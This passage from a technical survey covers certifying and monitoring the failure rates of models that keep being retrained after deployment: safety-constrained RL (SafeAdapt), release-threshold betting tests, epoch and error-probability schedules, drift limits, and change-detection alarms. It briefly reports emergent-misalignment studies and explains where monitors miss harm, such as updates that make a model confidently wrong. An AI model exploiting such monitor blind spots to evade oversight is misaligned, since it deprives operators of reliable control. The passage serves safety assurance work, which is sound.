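*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same method to reinforcement learning. An engineer supplies a rule that marks each action in each state as safe or unsafe, such as "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe". The program lists every state with at least one unsafe action and looks for a box of policies that all choose a safe action in each of those states. The researchers call this box a Rashomon set.

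The certified quantity is the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If a state has k safe actions and their total probability is above k/(k + 1), the most likely of them has a probability above 1/(k + 1). The unsafe actions have a total probability below 1/(k + 1), so a policy that always takes its most likely action will take a safe one. With two safe actions, for instance, a total above two thirds is enough. Training on the new task uses PPO, and after each step the program clips the parameters back into the box.

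The experiments used two grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross ice to a goal without falling into holes, and the new task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, the agent must collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones, and the new task moves the apples. The comparison methods were unconstrained PPO and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most on the old task. The table gives averages.

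| Environment | Method | Old task: critical states with a safe action | Old task: safe episodes | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4×4 | Unconstrained PPO | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | Unconstrained PPO | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
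| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Frozen Lake, 8×8 diagonal | Unconstrained PPO | 49% | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 79% | 12% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In the 4×4 Frozen Lake, unconstrained training left 88% of critical states safe but only 10% of episodes, because one bad state on the usual route is enough to end an episode. EWC did better. The paper lists only one penalty strength, and a stronger penalty might have preserved more safety, but no strength would give a guarantee because a large enough reward can always outweigh a penalty.

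SafeAdapt's theorem doesn't guarantee that the box contains a policy that can do either task. On the 8×8 grid, some of the policies SafeAdapt produced failed the new task, while both other methods always solved it. Its success rate of 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.33, is consistent with seven successes in eight runs, although the paper reports ten runs per setting.

The guarantee needs no correction for new inputs because the program checks every critical state. That is possible on a grid, but nobody can list every question a hospital might ask. The networks were also tiny. Based on the stated layer sizes, the 4×4 Frozen Lake policy has about 5,600 parameters, roughly a millionth as many as a 7-billion-parameter language model.

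### What a release threshold would require

The box method can be extended to selective risk by an argument that comes from the definitions, not from a published source. For each question, the extension uses the largest increment X_t(q) that any model in the box could produce. This is 1 − α if some model in the box would release a failing answer, −α if every model would release a passing one, and 0 otherwise. If the operator fixes the box first and then draws independent questions from one distribution, the usual betting test on these increments certifies the threshold for every model in the box.

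The example gate releases 400 of 1,000 answers, 40 of which fail, and the limit on the failure rate among released answers is 20%. Each released success contributes −0.2 and each released failure contributes 0.8, so the ordinary increments add up to 360 · (−0.2) + 40 · 0.8 = −40. Each withheld question on which the bounds can't rule out a released failure adds another 0.8, so 50 such questions bring the total to zero and leave no margin.

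That leaves little room for useful training. Interval bounds can't predict a verifier's verdict on an unknown text, so in practice they settle a question only by showing that no model in the box would change the answer. But the training is meant to change failing answers. The gate withholds 210 of these, and the box could leave at most 50 of them free to change.

Proving that a text stays the same is also hard, because the operator has to show that the chosen token keeps its lead at every position. With random sampling, this is possible if every model in the box uses the same random numbers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) uses this technique for a different proof. Khosravi and Huo sampled five to eight worked solutions per question in their live experiments. With five solutions of 500 tokens each, bounds that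 failed independently on one token in 1,000 would leave 92% of questions unsettled. Reducing that to 4% would require a failure rate of about one token in 60,000.

The bounds also widen quickly in large networks. If a unit has 4,096 inputs of size 1 and each weight may move by 0.001, its output can move by 4.1. If the next layer's weights average 0.0125 in size, each of its outputs can move by about 210, ignoring any normalisation between the layers. Part of this growth is real, because the box includes settings in which every weight moves in the worst direction. The rest arises because the method allows a different worst-case model for each question, even though a single model has to answer them all. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in deep networks the early layers may end up effectively frozen.

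A more practical use would be to freeze the language model and train only a linear layer that predicts, from the model's internal activations, whether an answer will fail. The answers and verdicts would then stay fixed, and the box would only have to bound the score. This setup is close to the hate-speech experiment. The operator could keep improving the release decision, but not the answers.

### Why low rank and KL penalties are not enough

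The rank of a LoRA update limits the directions in which a weight matrix can move but not how far it can move, since multiplying an update by 100 leaves its rank unchanged. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly. One of its set-ups uses a single rank-1 adapter with a scaling factor of 256.

Training even a handful of parameters can change the failure rate substantially. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers in a Qwen2.5 model with about 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Training this few parameters could also lower accuracy.

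Low-rank updates don't necessarily confine side effects either, so an operator can't assume that they are safer than full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code and asked it questions unrelated to code. After rank-32 LoRA training, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. Which method produces more misalignment depends on the data, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 19% misaligned answers.

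Freezing the parameters that seem to matter for safety has a similar weakness. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) used published methods to locate such parameters with ten different datasets. For most models, the parameters selected with all ten datasets made up 28% to 72% of those selected with at least one. Freezing some parameters proves nothing about the failure rate without a bound on what the remaining parameters can do.

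A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the training reward, so a high enough reward can outweigh it, as with EWC. With a coefficient of 0.001 on the divergence of a whole response, a gain of one percentage point in reward offsets 10 nats of divergence, five times the level at which Pinsker's inequality stops giving any bound. Morris and colleagues used this coefficient in a second set of experiments, where training 392 parameters of a mathematics-tuned Qwen model still raised its GSM8K accuracy by 20.5 points. A hard cap on the divergence would give a bound, but usually one too loose for a release threshold.

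### Certifying short updates

A small update can support a certificate of another kind if the operator can write it down in few bits. Zhu and colleagues prove a PAC-Bayes bound, which allows for the number of different updates that a short code could describe. With many sampled answers per prompt, the true accuracy is, with probability 1 − δ, at least the accuracy on m training prompts minus about

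√((C · ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)),

where C is the length of the update in bits. The bound holds for every update at once, so it survives retraining. It requires prompts drawn independently from one distribution and a code fixed in advance.

The 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained take up 208 bits, which gives a deduction of 10.3 percentage points with 7,500 prompts and δ = 0.05. A rank-16 adapter for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes up about 2.1 million bits at the same precision, and its deduction is far above 100 points. Zhu and colleagues therefore train a model with ordinary LoRA first, then train a copy with a much smaller adapter to imitate it and round off the adapter's values. In four domains, including mathematics and programming, their guaranteed accuracies were within 6% to 11% of the measured ones.

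*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives similar bounds for models that grade answers, which an operator might use as verifiers. Those bounds assume that the model producing the answers stays fixed, so they would no longer apply once the operator retrained it.

The theorem of Zhu and colleagues also allows rewards other than accuracy, so an operator could apply it to the release increment. In the example with 1,000 questions, that increment averages −0.04 per question. Reducing the deduction to 0.04 for a 208-bit update would take about 50,000 prompts with verdicts, or nearly five years of questions at a hospital that gets 200 a week.

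## Choosing epoch length and dividing the error probability

For a large language model, no certificate that is practical to obtain stays valid through unlimited training, so each certificate has to expire. The operator then starts a new epoch with a new drift budget and new evidence. Short epochs leave less time for drift, but the operator spends a larger share of each one certifying thresholds rather than releasing answers. Each new certificate could also be wrong, so the operator has to divide the error probability δ among the epochs.

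### The multi-epoch algorithm

Khosravi and Huo give a version of their algorithm in which the operator fixes the epoch boundaries in advance. At the start of epoch j, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. It revokes every certificate, so the gate releases nothing until a threshold qualifies again.
2. It sets the wealth of every threshold back to 1 and clears the running average that determines the stake.
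3. It gives each of the m thresholds an error probability of δ_q = 6δ/(π²mj²), so a threshold qualifies when its wealth reaches 1/δ_q.

With 15 thresholds and δ = 0.05, the bar is about 493 in the first epoch and 493j² in epoch j.

The wealth has to restart at 1 in each epoch because a crossing shows only that the threshold was safe on some round since the wealth was last 1. If the wealth carried over, that round could lie in an earlier epoch, and the current drift budget doesn't limit changes since then. The stake doesn't have to restart, because it may depend on anything in the past. An operator could keep the old running average and have a sensible stake from the first round of the new epoch. The published algorithm clears the average and has to learn the stake again.

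### Why the shares add up to δ

If every certificate had the full 5%, the errors would build up, as in the earlier example of 100 certificates. The shares in the multi-epoch algorithm prevent this:

1. At the start of epoch j, every wealth is 1. By Ville's inequality, whatever happened earlier, a threshold has a probability of at most δ_q of reaching its bar before it has had a safe round in this epoch. (With a drift budget ν charged to the test, "safe" here means a failure rate of at most α − ν.)
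2. Over the m thresholds, these probabilities add up to at most 6δ/(π²j²).
3. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the total over all epochs is at most δ, however many there are.

The argument holds even when the epochs are dependent, which is useful because the same training process produces every version of the model. Dubey and Huo prove a similar result for certificates whose number and timing depend on earlier results, provided the operator fixes each certificate's share of the error probability before drawing its data.

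The schedule gives most of δ to the early epochs. The first gets 61% of it, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%.

### What later epochs cost

In the worked example, the limit is 20%, the true failure rate is 10%, and log-wealth grows by 0.0367 per gated round at the best stake. The table gives the average number of gated rounds needed to certify one threshold, calculated from the definitions. The last column gives Khosravi and Huo's upper bound on the expected wait for a threshold that every answer passes, with no drift budget.

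| Epoch | Bar | Best stake (0.625) | Published stake (about 0.156) | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 493 | 169 | 432 | 2,881 |
| 10 | 49,348 | 295 | 754 | 4,723 |
| 100 | 4.9 million | 420 | 1,075 | 6,565 |

The bar is 100 times higher at epoch 10 than at epoch 1, but at the best stake, reaching it takes only ln 100/0.0367, or about 126, more rounds. Going from epoch 10 to epoch 100 adds about another 126 rounds.

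No valid test could do much better than the best stake. Khosravi and Huo also prove a lower bound, which is about 168 rounds in the first epoch. Their upper bound is 17 times as high, partly because its proof uses a stake of half the margin (0.05 in the example), which is far too cautious. They call their procedure rate-optimal, but that describes only how the waiting time grows as the margin and the error probability shrink, so the constant factor can still be large.

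Changing the divisor in the published rule would close most of the gap between the two stakes. For a true failure rate r, setting the derivative of the growth rate to zero gives a best stake of (α − r)/(α(1 − α)), but the published rule divides the estimated margin by (1 − α)². Dividing by α(1 − α) would bring the stake in the example to 0.625, which equals the published cap. The guarantee would still hold, because the cap keeps the stake within the permitted range.

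This change matters more under a strict limit. At the hospital's 5% cap, with a true failure rate of 2.5%, the published stake is 19 times too small, so the first certificate would take about 9,100 gated rounds, compared with 775 at the best stake.

The formula in the paper's main text is slower still, because it averages the increments over all rounds instead of only those that pass the gate, as the pseudocode does. If half of all answers pass, averaging over all rounds halves the stake again and raises the first-epoch figure in the worked example from 432 gated rounds to about 827.

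Dubey and Huo calibrate each certificate on a fixed number of labelled questions, so the smaller share of δ given to later certificates leads to a looser bound instead of a longer wait. With 1,000 questions per certificate, their bound on the miss rate rose from 0.121 to 0.150 over 100 certificates. To keep the bound level, an operator would need to increase the number of questions only in proportion to the logarithm of the certificate's position in the sequence.

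### Three promises

The j² schedule gives a guarantee for the whole deployment, with no limit on the number of epochs. An operator that knows the number of epochs R in advance can give each one δ/R. It could also give every epoch the full δ and guarantee each one separately. The table compares how many gated rounds each option needs at the best stake.

| Promise | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 100 |
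|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong certificate in any number of epochs | 169 | 295 | 420 |
| No wrong certificate in 100 epochs | 281 | 281 | 281 |
| No wrong certificate in this epoch | 155 | 155 | 155 |

Each guarantee holds with probability 95%. Over 100 epochs, the schedule with j² takes about 36,700 gated rounds and the equal split about 28,100. The equal split is slower for the first seven epochs and faster from the eighth. It suits a contract with an end date, but it leaves no error probability for a 101st epoch.

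A separate promise for each epoch is the easiest to meet and may be enough for a user, who cares whether today's certificate is right. But on average, up to 5% of epochs could have a wrong certificate, or 2.6 a year with weekly epochs. The hospital breaches its contract if the failure rate exceeds the cap at any time, so it needs one of the other two promises.

An operator that wants no limit on the number of epochs can also flatten the schedule, since any shares that add up to δ are valid. Making the shares proportional to 1/j^1.1 instead of 1/j² gives early epochs smaller shares and later epochs larger ones. It changes the three figures in the first row to about 220, 289 and 358.

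### The published advice on epoch length

Khosravi and Huo advise epochs of 1,000 to 2,000 rounds under moderate shift, and 200 to 500 if the operator updates the model more aggressively, for example after every batch. They estimate that recertification takes roughly 100 to 400 rounds.

Their rounds include questions whose answers don't pass the gate. If half the answers pass, the gated figures in the worked example double. The next table shows the share of an epoch that would remain after the average certification time, or zero if certification takes longer than the epoch. Each cell lists the percentages for epochs 1, 10 and 100.

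| Epoch length in questions | Best stake | Published stake |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 32%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 1,000 | 66%, 41%, 16% | 14%, 0%, 0% |
| 2,000 | 83%, 71%, 58% | 57%, 25%, 0% |

The advice for aggressive updates would therefore leave this operator with almost nothing to release. An epoch of 200 questions is too short even at the start, when certification takes about 338 questions at the best stake. Certification times also vary a lot between runs, so the operator needs about 335 gated rounds, or 670 questions, for a 95% chance of certifying the threshold in the first epoch.

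The estimate of 100 to 400 rounds is more plausible for an easier case. In one of Khosravi and Huo's simulations, with a limit of 30%, certifying a threshold took 337 rounds on average. But that simulation had only one epoch, so it didn't include the rising bar. They list no test of the multi-epoch version.

### A speed limit on drift

A longer epoch leaves more time to certify a threshold, but it needs a larger drift budget, which makes certification slower. Above a certain drift speed, no epoch length works. The following derivation of that speed comes from the definitions, not from a published source.

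Suppose the failure rate at a threshold can change by at most ρ per gated round, and the epoch lasts n gated rounds. The drift budget is then ρn, and if the operator charges it to the test, the remaining margin is η − ρn. For small margins, the growth rate at the best stake is approximately the squared margin divided by 2α(1 − α). The certification time is therefore about

K/(η − ρn)², where K = 2α(1 − α) · ln(1/δ_q).

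The threshold qualifies before the epoch ends only if this is at most n, which means

n · (η − ρn)² ≥ K.

The left side is small for a short epoch, because n is small, and for a long one, because drift uses up the margin. Setting its derivative to zero gives n = η/(3ρ), where the left side equals 4η³/(27ρ). Certification is therefore possible only if

ρ ≤ 4η³/(27K).

In the first epoch of the worked example, K is 0.32 · 6.20, or about 1.98, and the failure rate can move by at most 0.0075 percentage points per gated round, or 0.75 points a week at 100 gated rounds a week. At that speed, the best epoch lasts about 450 gated rounds, and the operator uses all of them for certification.

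If drift is slower than the limit, n = η/(3ρ) is still the best length, because it maximises the share of the epoch that remains after certification. At any such speed, the drift budget is a third of the margin, and certification takes about 450 rounds in the example. At half the speed limit, the epoch lasts about 900 rounds and the operator has a certificate for half of them. At a tenth of the limit, the epoch lasts about 4,500 rounds and the certificate covers 90% of them.

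The approximation of the growth rate makes the limit somewhat too strict. With the exact growth rate, the limit is 0.0098 points per round, with epochs of about 370 rounds. But the derivation assumes that the failure rate stays at 10% while evidence accumulates. If it rises at the full speed ρ throughout the epoch, the approximate limit falls by about a third, to 0.0050 points per round. These figures are all based on average certification times, so an operator that wants to be fairly sure of getting a certificate needs slower drift.

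The limit also tightens as the bar rises, from 0.0043 points per round in epoch 10 to 0.0030 in epoch 100. Under the j² schedule, drift at a constant speed will eventually exceed the limit, even if it starts below it.

The drift limit is proportional to the cube of the margin, so halving the margin cuts the limit to an eighth. For the hospital, with a 5% cap and a 2.5% failure rate, the limit is about 0.0004 points per gated round. At 100 gated rounds a week, that is 0.04 points a week, with epochs of 21 weeks. The hospital has no practical way to measure drift this slow.

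Khosravi and Huo estimated a slack of about 0.40 over 800 live rounds. That averages 0.05 percentage points per round, nearly seven times the limit in the worked example. An operator that accepted this estimate couldn't certify the example threshold at any epoch length. But much of the estimate may be noise, so it doesn't prove that certification would have failed.

The paper's rule for epoch length allows too much drift. It limits the allowed drift per round to the grid step divided by the epoch length. With 15 thresholds spaced evenly from 0 to 1 and an epoch of 1,000 rounds, that is 0.0071 percentage points per round, or 7.1 points in total. If the test has to allow for all of this drift, certification takes about 1,590 gated rounds, which is longer than the epoch. At the same rate of drift, an epoch of 450 gated rounds has to allow for only 3.2 points, and certification takes about 330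 rounds. The rule also compares a change in failure rate with a distance on the score scale, which makes sense only if the failure rate rises with the score at a slope of about 1.

### Restart schedules for bandits

Researchers have studied a similar trade-off in multi-armed bandits, where a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts. If these averages change, old results become misleading, but a gambler who discards them has to learn the payouts again. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, describe this as a tension between remembering and forgetting. They assume that the largest change in any arm's average payout from one round to the next, summed over T rounds, is at most V_T, which they call the variation budget.

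Their method runs a standard bandit algorithm and restarts it from nothing every

(k ln k)^(1/3) · (T/V_T)^(2/3)

rounds. With two arms, 5,000 rounds and a variation budget of 3, that means a restart every 157 rounds. The regret, which is the expected shortfall compared with always playing the currently best arm, is then of order (k · ln k · V_T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Besbes and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this in the worst case, except by a factor that depends on the logarithm of k. In their proof, a slightly better arm is chosen at random at the start of each batch of rounds, and the batch is too short for anyone to find it reliably.

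With an average drift of ρ = V_T/T per round, the time between restarts is proportional to ρ^(−2/3) and the regret per round to ρ^(1/3). The speed limit for certificates leads to the same powers. Solving it for the margin gives the smallest margin that an operator can certify:

η = (27Kρ/4)^(1/3).

The matching epoch length, η/(3ρ), is proportional to ρ^(−2/3). If drift becomes eight times as fast, the operator needs twice the margin and epochs a quarter as long. The powers match those in the bandit problem because, in both problems, statistical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, while the possible drift grows in proportion to that number. Drift reduces a bandit player's winnings, whereas here it reduces coverage, because a wider margin usually requires a stricter threshold.

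The bandit result can't replace a drift budget, because regret is a total over the whole run, so a few bad stretches are acceptable if the rest goes well. In simulations, Besbes and colleagues either spread a variation budget of 3 over the whole run or used it all in the first third, and regret grew at close to the predicted rate in both cases. Concentrated drift is a bigger problem for a certificate, because it can exceed the budget of the epoch it falls in. If most of the drift comes from a few large updates, it makes more sense to start epochs at those updates than at equal intervals.

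The restart formula also requires the gambler to know V_T, how much the payouts will change, in advance. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) removes that requirement with a method called MASTER, which schedules runs of different lengths for copies of a learning algorithm, with only one copy acting at a time. Short runs are meant to catch large changes quickly, while long runs are meant to catch small ones. MASTER restarts everything if payouts rise well above the upper limit it has estimated or fall well short of its predictions. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret matches the best possible for a gambler who knows V_T.

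That guarantee may have little practical value. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, 2024) proves that MASTER's tests for change don't trigger in runs of practical length, so the algorithm performs much like one that restarts at random. In simulations, methods designed to detect changes quickly did consistently better.

Even a good detector wouldn't remove the need for a drift budget, because the operator keeps releasing answers until the detector raises an alarm. The alarm can end an epoch early, but only a bound on drift covers the answers already released.

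### Deploying less often than training

An operator can slow the drift that users experience without slowing training by keeping one version of the model in service while it trains another, then deploying the new version at the next epoch boundary. Training then causes no drift within the epoch, so the drift budget has to cover only changes in the mix of questions.

This also uses less of the error probability δ. Dubey and Huo prove that an operator that keeps one certified configuration uses error probability for its certificate only once, no matter how many questions the model answers or how often anyone checks the results. The amount used depends on the number of certificates, so training steps between deployments use none of δ.

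Suppose the hospital's contract lasts three years, its mix of questions doesn't change, and 100 answers a week pass the gate. The table divides δ equally among the deployments and uses the best stake, with a true failure rate of 2.5% and a cap of 5%. It assumes the hospital certifies each version on live questions after deploying it.

| New version every | Deployments in three years | Average time to certify | Share of time with a certificate |
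|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 156 | 13.4 weeks | 0% |
| Quarter | 12 | 10.2 weeks | 21% |
| Half-year | 6 | 9.4 weeks | 64% |
| Year | 3 | 8.5 weeks | 84% |

If the hospital certifies each weekly version separately, it will practically never release an answer. With yearly versions it can release answers most of the time, but its users get a model up to a year old. Deploying a new version leaves the hospital without a certificate for about two months, so the improvement has to be worth that much lost service.

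For some systems, infrequent deployment would also make training harder. Cursor, for example, can't collect the data for Tab's next training step until it has deployed the latest version. The hospital doesn't have this problem because its verifier is a program, which can grade the training version's answers to stored questions without anyone seeing them.

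## Detecting a stale certificate and resetting it

Under a fixed schedule, a stale certificate stays in force until the current epoch ends. Suppose an epoch in the worked example lasts 2,000 gated rounds, and an update halfway through raises the failure rate from 10% to 35%. The operator then releases another 1,000 answers, about 350 of which fail, before the scheduled reset. An operator who watches for signs of harm can reset the certificate much earlier.

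### The published warning signs

Khosravi and Huo recommend two diagnostics for their multi-epoch algorithm. One compares the running risk at the deployed threshold with the certified bound, which is α plus an allowance for chance. The other tracks the score's Brier error over a sliding window. If the error stays more than 20% above its warm-up level, they take this as an early sign that the frontier may have dropped and advise resetting early. Their pseudocode resets only at preset boundaries, so a reset triggered this way needs its own proof of validity.

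The running risk responds slowly. After 1,000 safe releases, it takes 667 more at a failure rate of 35% to reach the limit, as calculated earlier. Exceeding the bound with Hoeffding's allowance for a single check (δ = 0.05) takes about 1,035 instead of 667, and about 360 of those answers fail. An allowance valid at every round would be wider and delay the signal further.

The Brier signal can be quicker, but it is noisy in small windows. If every answer has a stated confidence of 75% and is right 75% of the time, the Brier error averages 0.1875, close to the 0.188 that Khosravi and Huo measured at the start of their live mathematics run. In a window of 100 answers, chance alone raises the error by more than 20% about 4% of the time. With one separate window a week, the chance of at least one false signal in a year is roughly 90%. Requiring a sustained rise helps, but Khosravi and Huo don't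 define how long the rise must last.

The signal can also miss serious harm, because its average includes answers the gate withholds. For example, a gate under the hospital's 5% cap might release 40% of answers. The released answers have a stated confidence of 97.5% and fail 2.5% of the time, while the withheld answers have a stated confidence of 65% and fail 35% of the time. If an update raises the failure rate among released answers to 10%, twice the cap, and changes nothing else, the Brier error over all answers rises by only 19.5%.

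Sometimes an operator can check directly for changes to the system. In Dubey and Huo's system, which keeps documents at separate sites, each site sends a digest of its model, retriever and documents with every message, and the central server compares it with the digest recorded at certification. This check reduced the share of questions with a miss rate above the certified level after an uncertified change from 29.8% to 0.4%. However, a digest cannot detect changes in the questions or show whether a change did any harm.

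### Betting on failures

An alarm process tests for harm directly by reversing the bet behind the certificate. Each verdict multiplies the alarm's wealth by 1 + λ_t · X_t(q) instead of 1 − λ_t · X_t(q), where the stake λ_t is between 0 and 1/α. If the threshold is safe on every round, this wealth can't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

In the worked example, the best stake against a failure rate of 35% is 0.9375. A failure then multiplies the wealth by 1.75 and a pass multiplies it by 0.8125, so log-wealth grows by about 0.061 per gated round on average. Starting from 1 at the update, the wealth reaches 20 after about 49 rounds, 17 of them failures. Waiting for the earlier evidence of safety to be cancelled out would take 187 rounds.

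But a process that has been running since deployment will have a wealth below 1 when the update comes, because at a failure rate of 10% the same stake loses 0.131 in log-wealth per round. After 1,000 safe rounds, the process would need about 2,200 bad rounds to recover and raise the alarm.

The remedy is to divide the starting money among gamblers who begin at different times. A new gambler starts every 100 rounds, and the m-th gambler gets a share of 1/(m(m + 1)), so that the shares add up to 1. The gambler who starts right after round 1,000 is the eleventh, with a share of 1/132. To bring the total to 20 alone, that gambler has to multiply this share by 2,640, which takes about 129 rounds. This is slower than the ideal 49 but much faster than 2,200. Dubey and Huo prove that the average delay of such a mixture grows only logarithmically with the time before the change.

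### Tests of the running risk

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) sets out the version of sequential risk monitoring that later work builds on. The method is meant to ignore harmless changes in the data. The operator sets a tolerance ε, and the test raises an alarm only if a model's risk in deployment exceeds its risk on the original data by more than ε.

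The test computes an upper confidence bound U on the original risk, once, from held-out data. It then recomputes a lower bound L_t on the running risk after each verdict, using a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. It raises an alarm when L_t > U + ε. If both bounds hold and no harmful change has occurred, then

L_t ≤ running risk ≤ original risk + ε ≤ U + ε,

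so no alarm is possible. A false alarm therefore requires one of the bounds to fail, and the probabilities of the two failures add up to the total error probability. An operator with a fixed limit can compare L_t with α directly and doesn't need the first bound.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this on artificially damaged images. A small network trained on clean handwritten digits received batches of 50 images, and the test checked for a 10-point rise in the error rate. Only shifting the digits sideways was consistently harmful, although it was arguably the mildest change to a human eye. In a second test, they added fog to photographs at three strengths, and only the thickest fog consistently triggered the alarm.

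Their hypothesis concerns the average since deployment, so a long good record hides recent harm, as it does with a plain running risk. The version for drifting data also assumes that cases are independent. Betting on each round's increment doesn't require independence, but it tests a stricter hypothesis, that the threshold is safe on every round given everything before it. Suppose the failure rate is usually 5% but rises to 50% in occasional bursts that make up a tenth of the rounds. The average is 9.5%, well within a 20% limit, but the threshold is unsafe during each burst, so an alarm there isn't false. The operator has to decide from the contract which hypothesis to test, and the hospital's contract calls for the stricter one.

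### Monitoring a model that adapts

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test monitors a fixed model. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends it to image classifiers that keep updating their weights on unlabelled inputs during deployment. The extended test averages the risk of whichever version was in use at each step and compares that average with the original version's risk on the original data. Keeping this reference fixed guards against bio-creep, in which small losses between successive versions add up to a large one.

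These classifiers get no labels in deployment, so Schirmer and colleagues use uncertainty in place of errors. A prediction counts as flagged if one minus its highest class probability exceeds a cut-off. For any version, the error rate equals

share flagged − share flagged but correct + share unflagged but wrong.

The last two quantities can't be measured without labels, so the method assumes that, on average over time, the share flagged but correct is at most its value for the original model plus the share unflagged but wrong. The average error rate is then at least the average share flagged minus the original model's share flagged but correct. If 8% of all cases were flagged but correct under the original model, and the current versions flag 40% on average, the average error rate is at least 32%.

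Adaptation changes the scale of a model's uncertainty, so the method also resets the cut-off for each new version, using the same 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment. With a tolerance of 5 points and a total false-alarm probability of 20%, the alarm fired within 25 steps for every adaptation method on heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs. It did not fire on uncorrupted photographs, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but remained within tolerance. Schirmer and colleagues also set one model's learning rate so high that the model collapsed and gave every image the same label. The alarm fired shortly after the risk crossed the limit, even though it relied on the collapsed model's own uncertainty.

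The assumption mostly held, with slight violations early in some streams. On the most heavily corrupted images, it failed throughout for a model that did not adapt. For methods that adjust only a classifier's last layer, the bound based on uncertainty was so loose that the alarm missed severe shifts. Using the distance to the nearest class prototype instead worked better.

An update that makes the model confidently wrong is the worrying case for a release gate. The share of cases that are wrong but unflagged then rises, so the assumption still holds and the bound remains true, but fewer cases are flagged and the alarm may never fire. The earlier update that made samples agree more often has this effect. An operator who has verdicts should therefore use them. Reinforcement learning updates the model on past verdicts as well as inputs, and a betting process covers this because its proof conditions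 on the entire past.

When verifying many answers is impractical, a small labelled sample can still help estimate risk. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines such a sample with automatic judgements of many unlabelled answers. Suppose an automatic judge marks 30% of the unlabelled answers as failures. On the labelled sample, it marks 28% as failures, while the verifier fails 12%. The judge overstates the failure rate on the labelled sample by 16 percentage points, so the estimated risk is 30 − 16 = 14%.

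The false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the judge is, but it requires labelled and unlabelled answers to come from the same distribution. A hospital where staff check only suspicious answers therefore couldn't use it. A poor judge can still slow detection. When the judge has full weight, a single step's estimate can range from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, and the bound has to allow for this wider range. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the judge's weight as results come in, using only earlier data. They report earlier and more accurate detection than with labels alone or with no labels, in tasks that include monitoring a language model. The hospital gains little from this because its verifier is a program that can check every answer.

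### Detectors that restart themselves

The tests described so far limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Classical change detectors instead limit how often false alarms occur, so they can discard evidence from a long safe period.

CUSUM, from the 1950s, restarts a wealth process whenever it falls below 1. With the factor 1 + λX_t for each verdict, its value is

C_t = max(C_{t−1}, 1) · (1 + λX_t).

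The Shiryaev–Roberts detector adds one new unit of money on every round:

S_t = (S_{t−1} + 1) · (1 + λX_t).

This is also the simplest e-detector, a detector that adds up e-processes started at different times. If the threshold is safe, S_t grows by at most 1 per round on average, so its expected value when it first reaches a bar c is at most the expected number of rounds taken. That value is at least c, so the average time to a false alarm is also at least c. CUSUM has the same guarantee, because C_t is the largest of the terms that make up S_t and can't reach the bar before S_t does. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a more general result by Lorden from 1971. If an operator starts a new test every round, each with error probability δ, and stops at the first rejection, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ.

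A bar of 20 would thus guarantee an average of only 20 rounds between false alarms. With a bar of 10,000, CUSUM needs about 151 rounds to detect the jump to 35%, no matter how long the threshold was safe beforehand. At 100 gated rounds a week, 10,000 rounds take almost two years. If false alarms came at exactly that average rate, a three-year contract would have a 79% chance of at least one. This is the worst case, in which the failure rate is right at the limit. False alarms are much rarer when the failure rate is comfortably below it.

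Detectors based on backward confidence sequences don't need a stake. They compute one confidence range for the risk from the first verdict forwards and another from the latest verdict backwards, and signal a change when the two do not overlap. The two-sided form also reacts when the risk falls, or when it rises but stays within the limit, for example from 10% to 15%, so an operator would have to add a comparison with the limit.

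Dubey and Huo compared several monitors on 2,000 simulated streams. The miss rate was exactly at its 10% limit for the first 2,000 questions, then rose for the next 3,000. The table includes a staking rule by Timans and colleagues (2025), which Dubey and Huo ran within their monitor. The rule sets the stake from the last 365 outcomes, without discarding any wealth.

| Monitor | Detected a rise to 12.3% | Median delay for a rise to 19% | False alarms within 20,000 questions |
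|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, stake based on all past outcomes | 60.3% | 514 | 2.7% |
| Betting, mixed memories and start dates | 75.8% | 219 | 4.3% |
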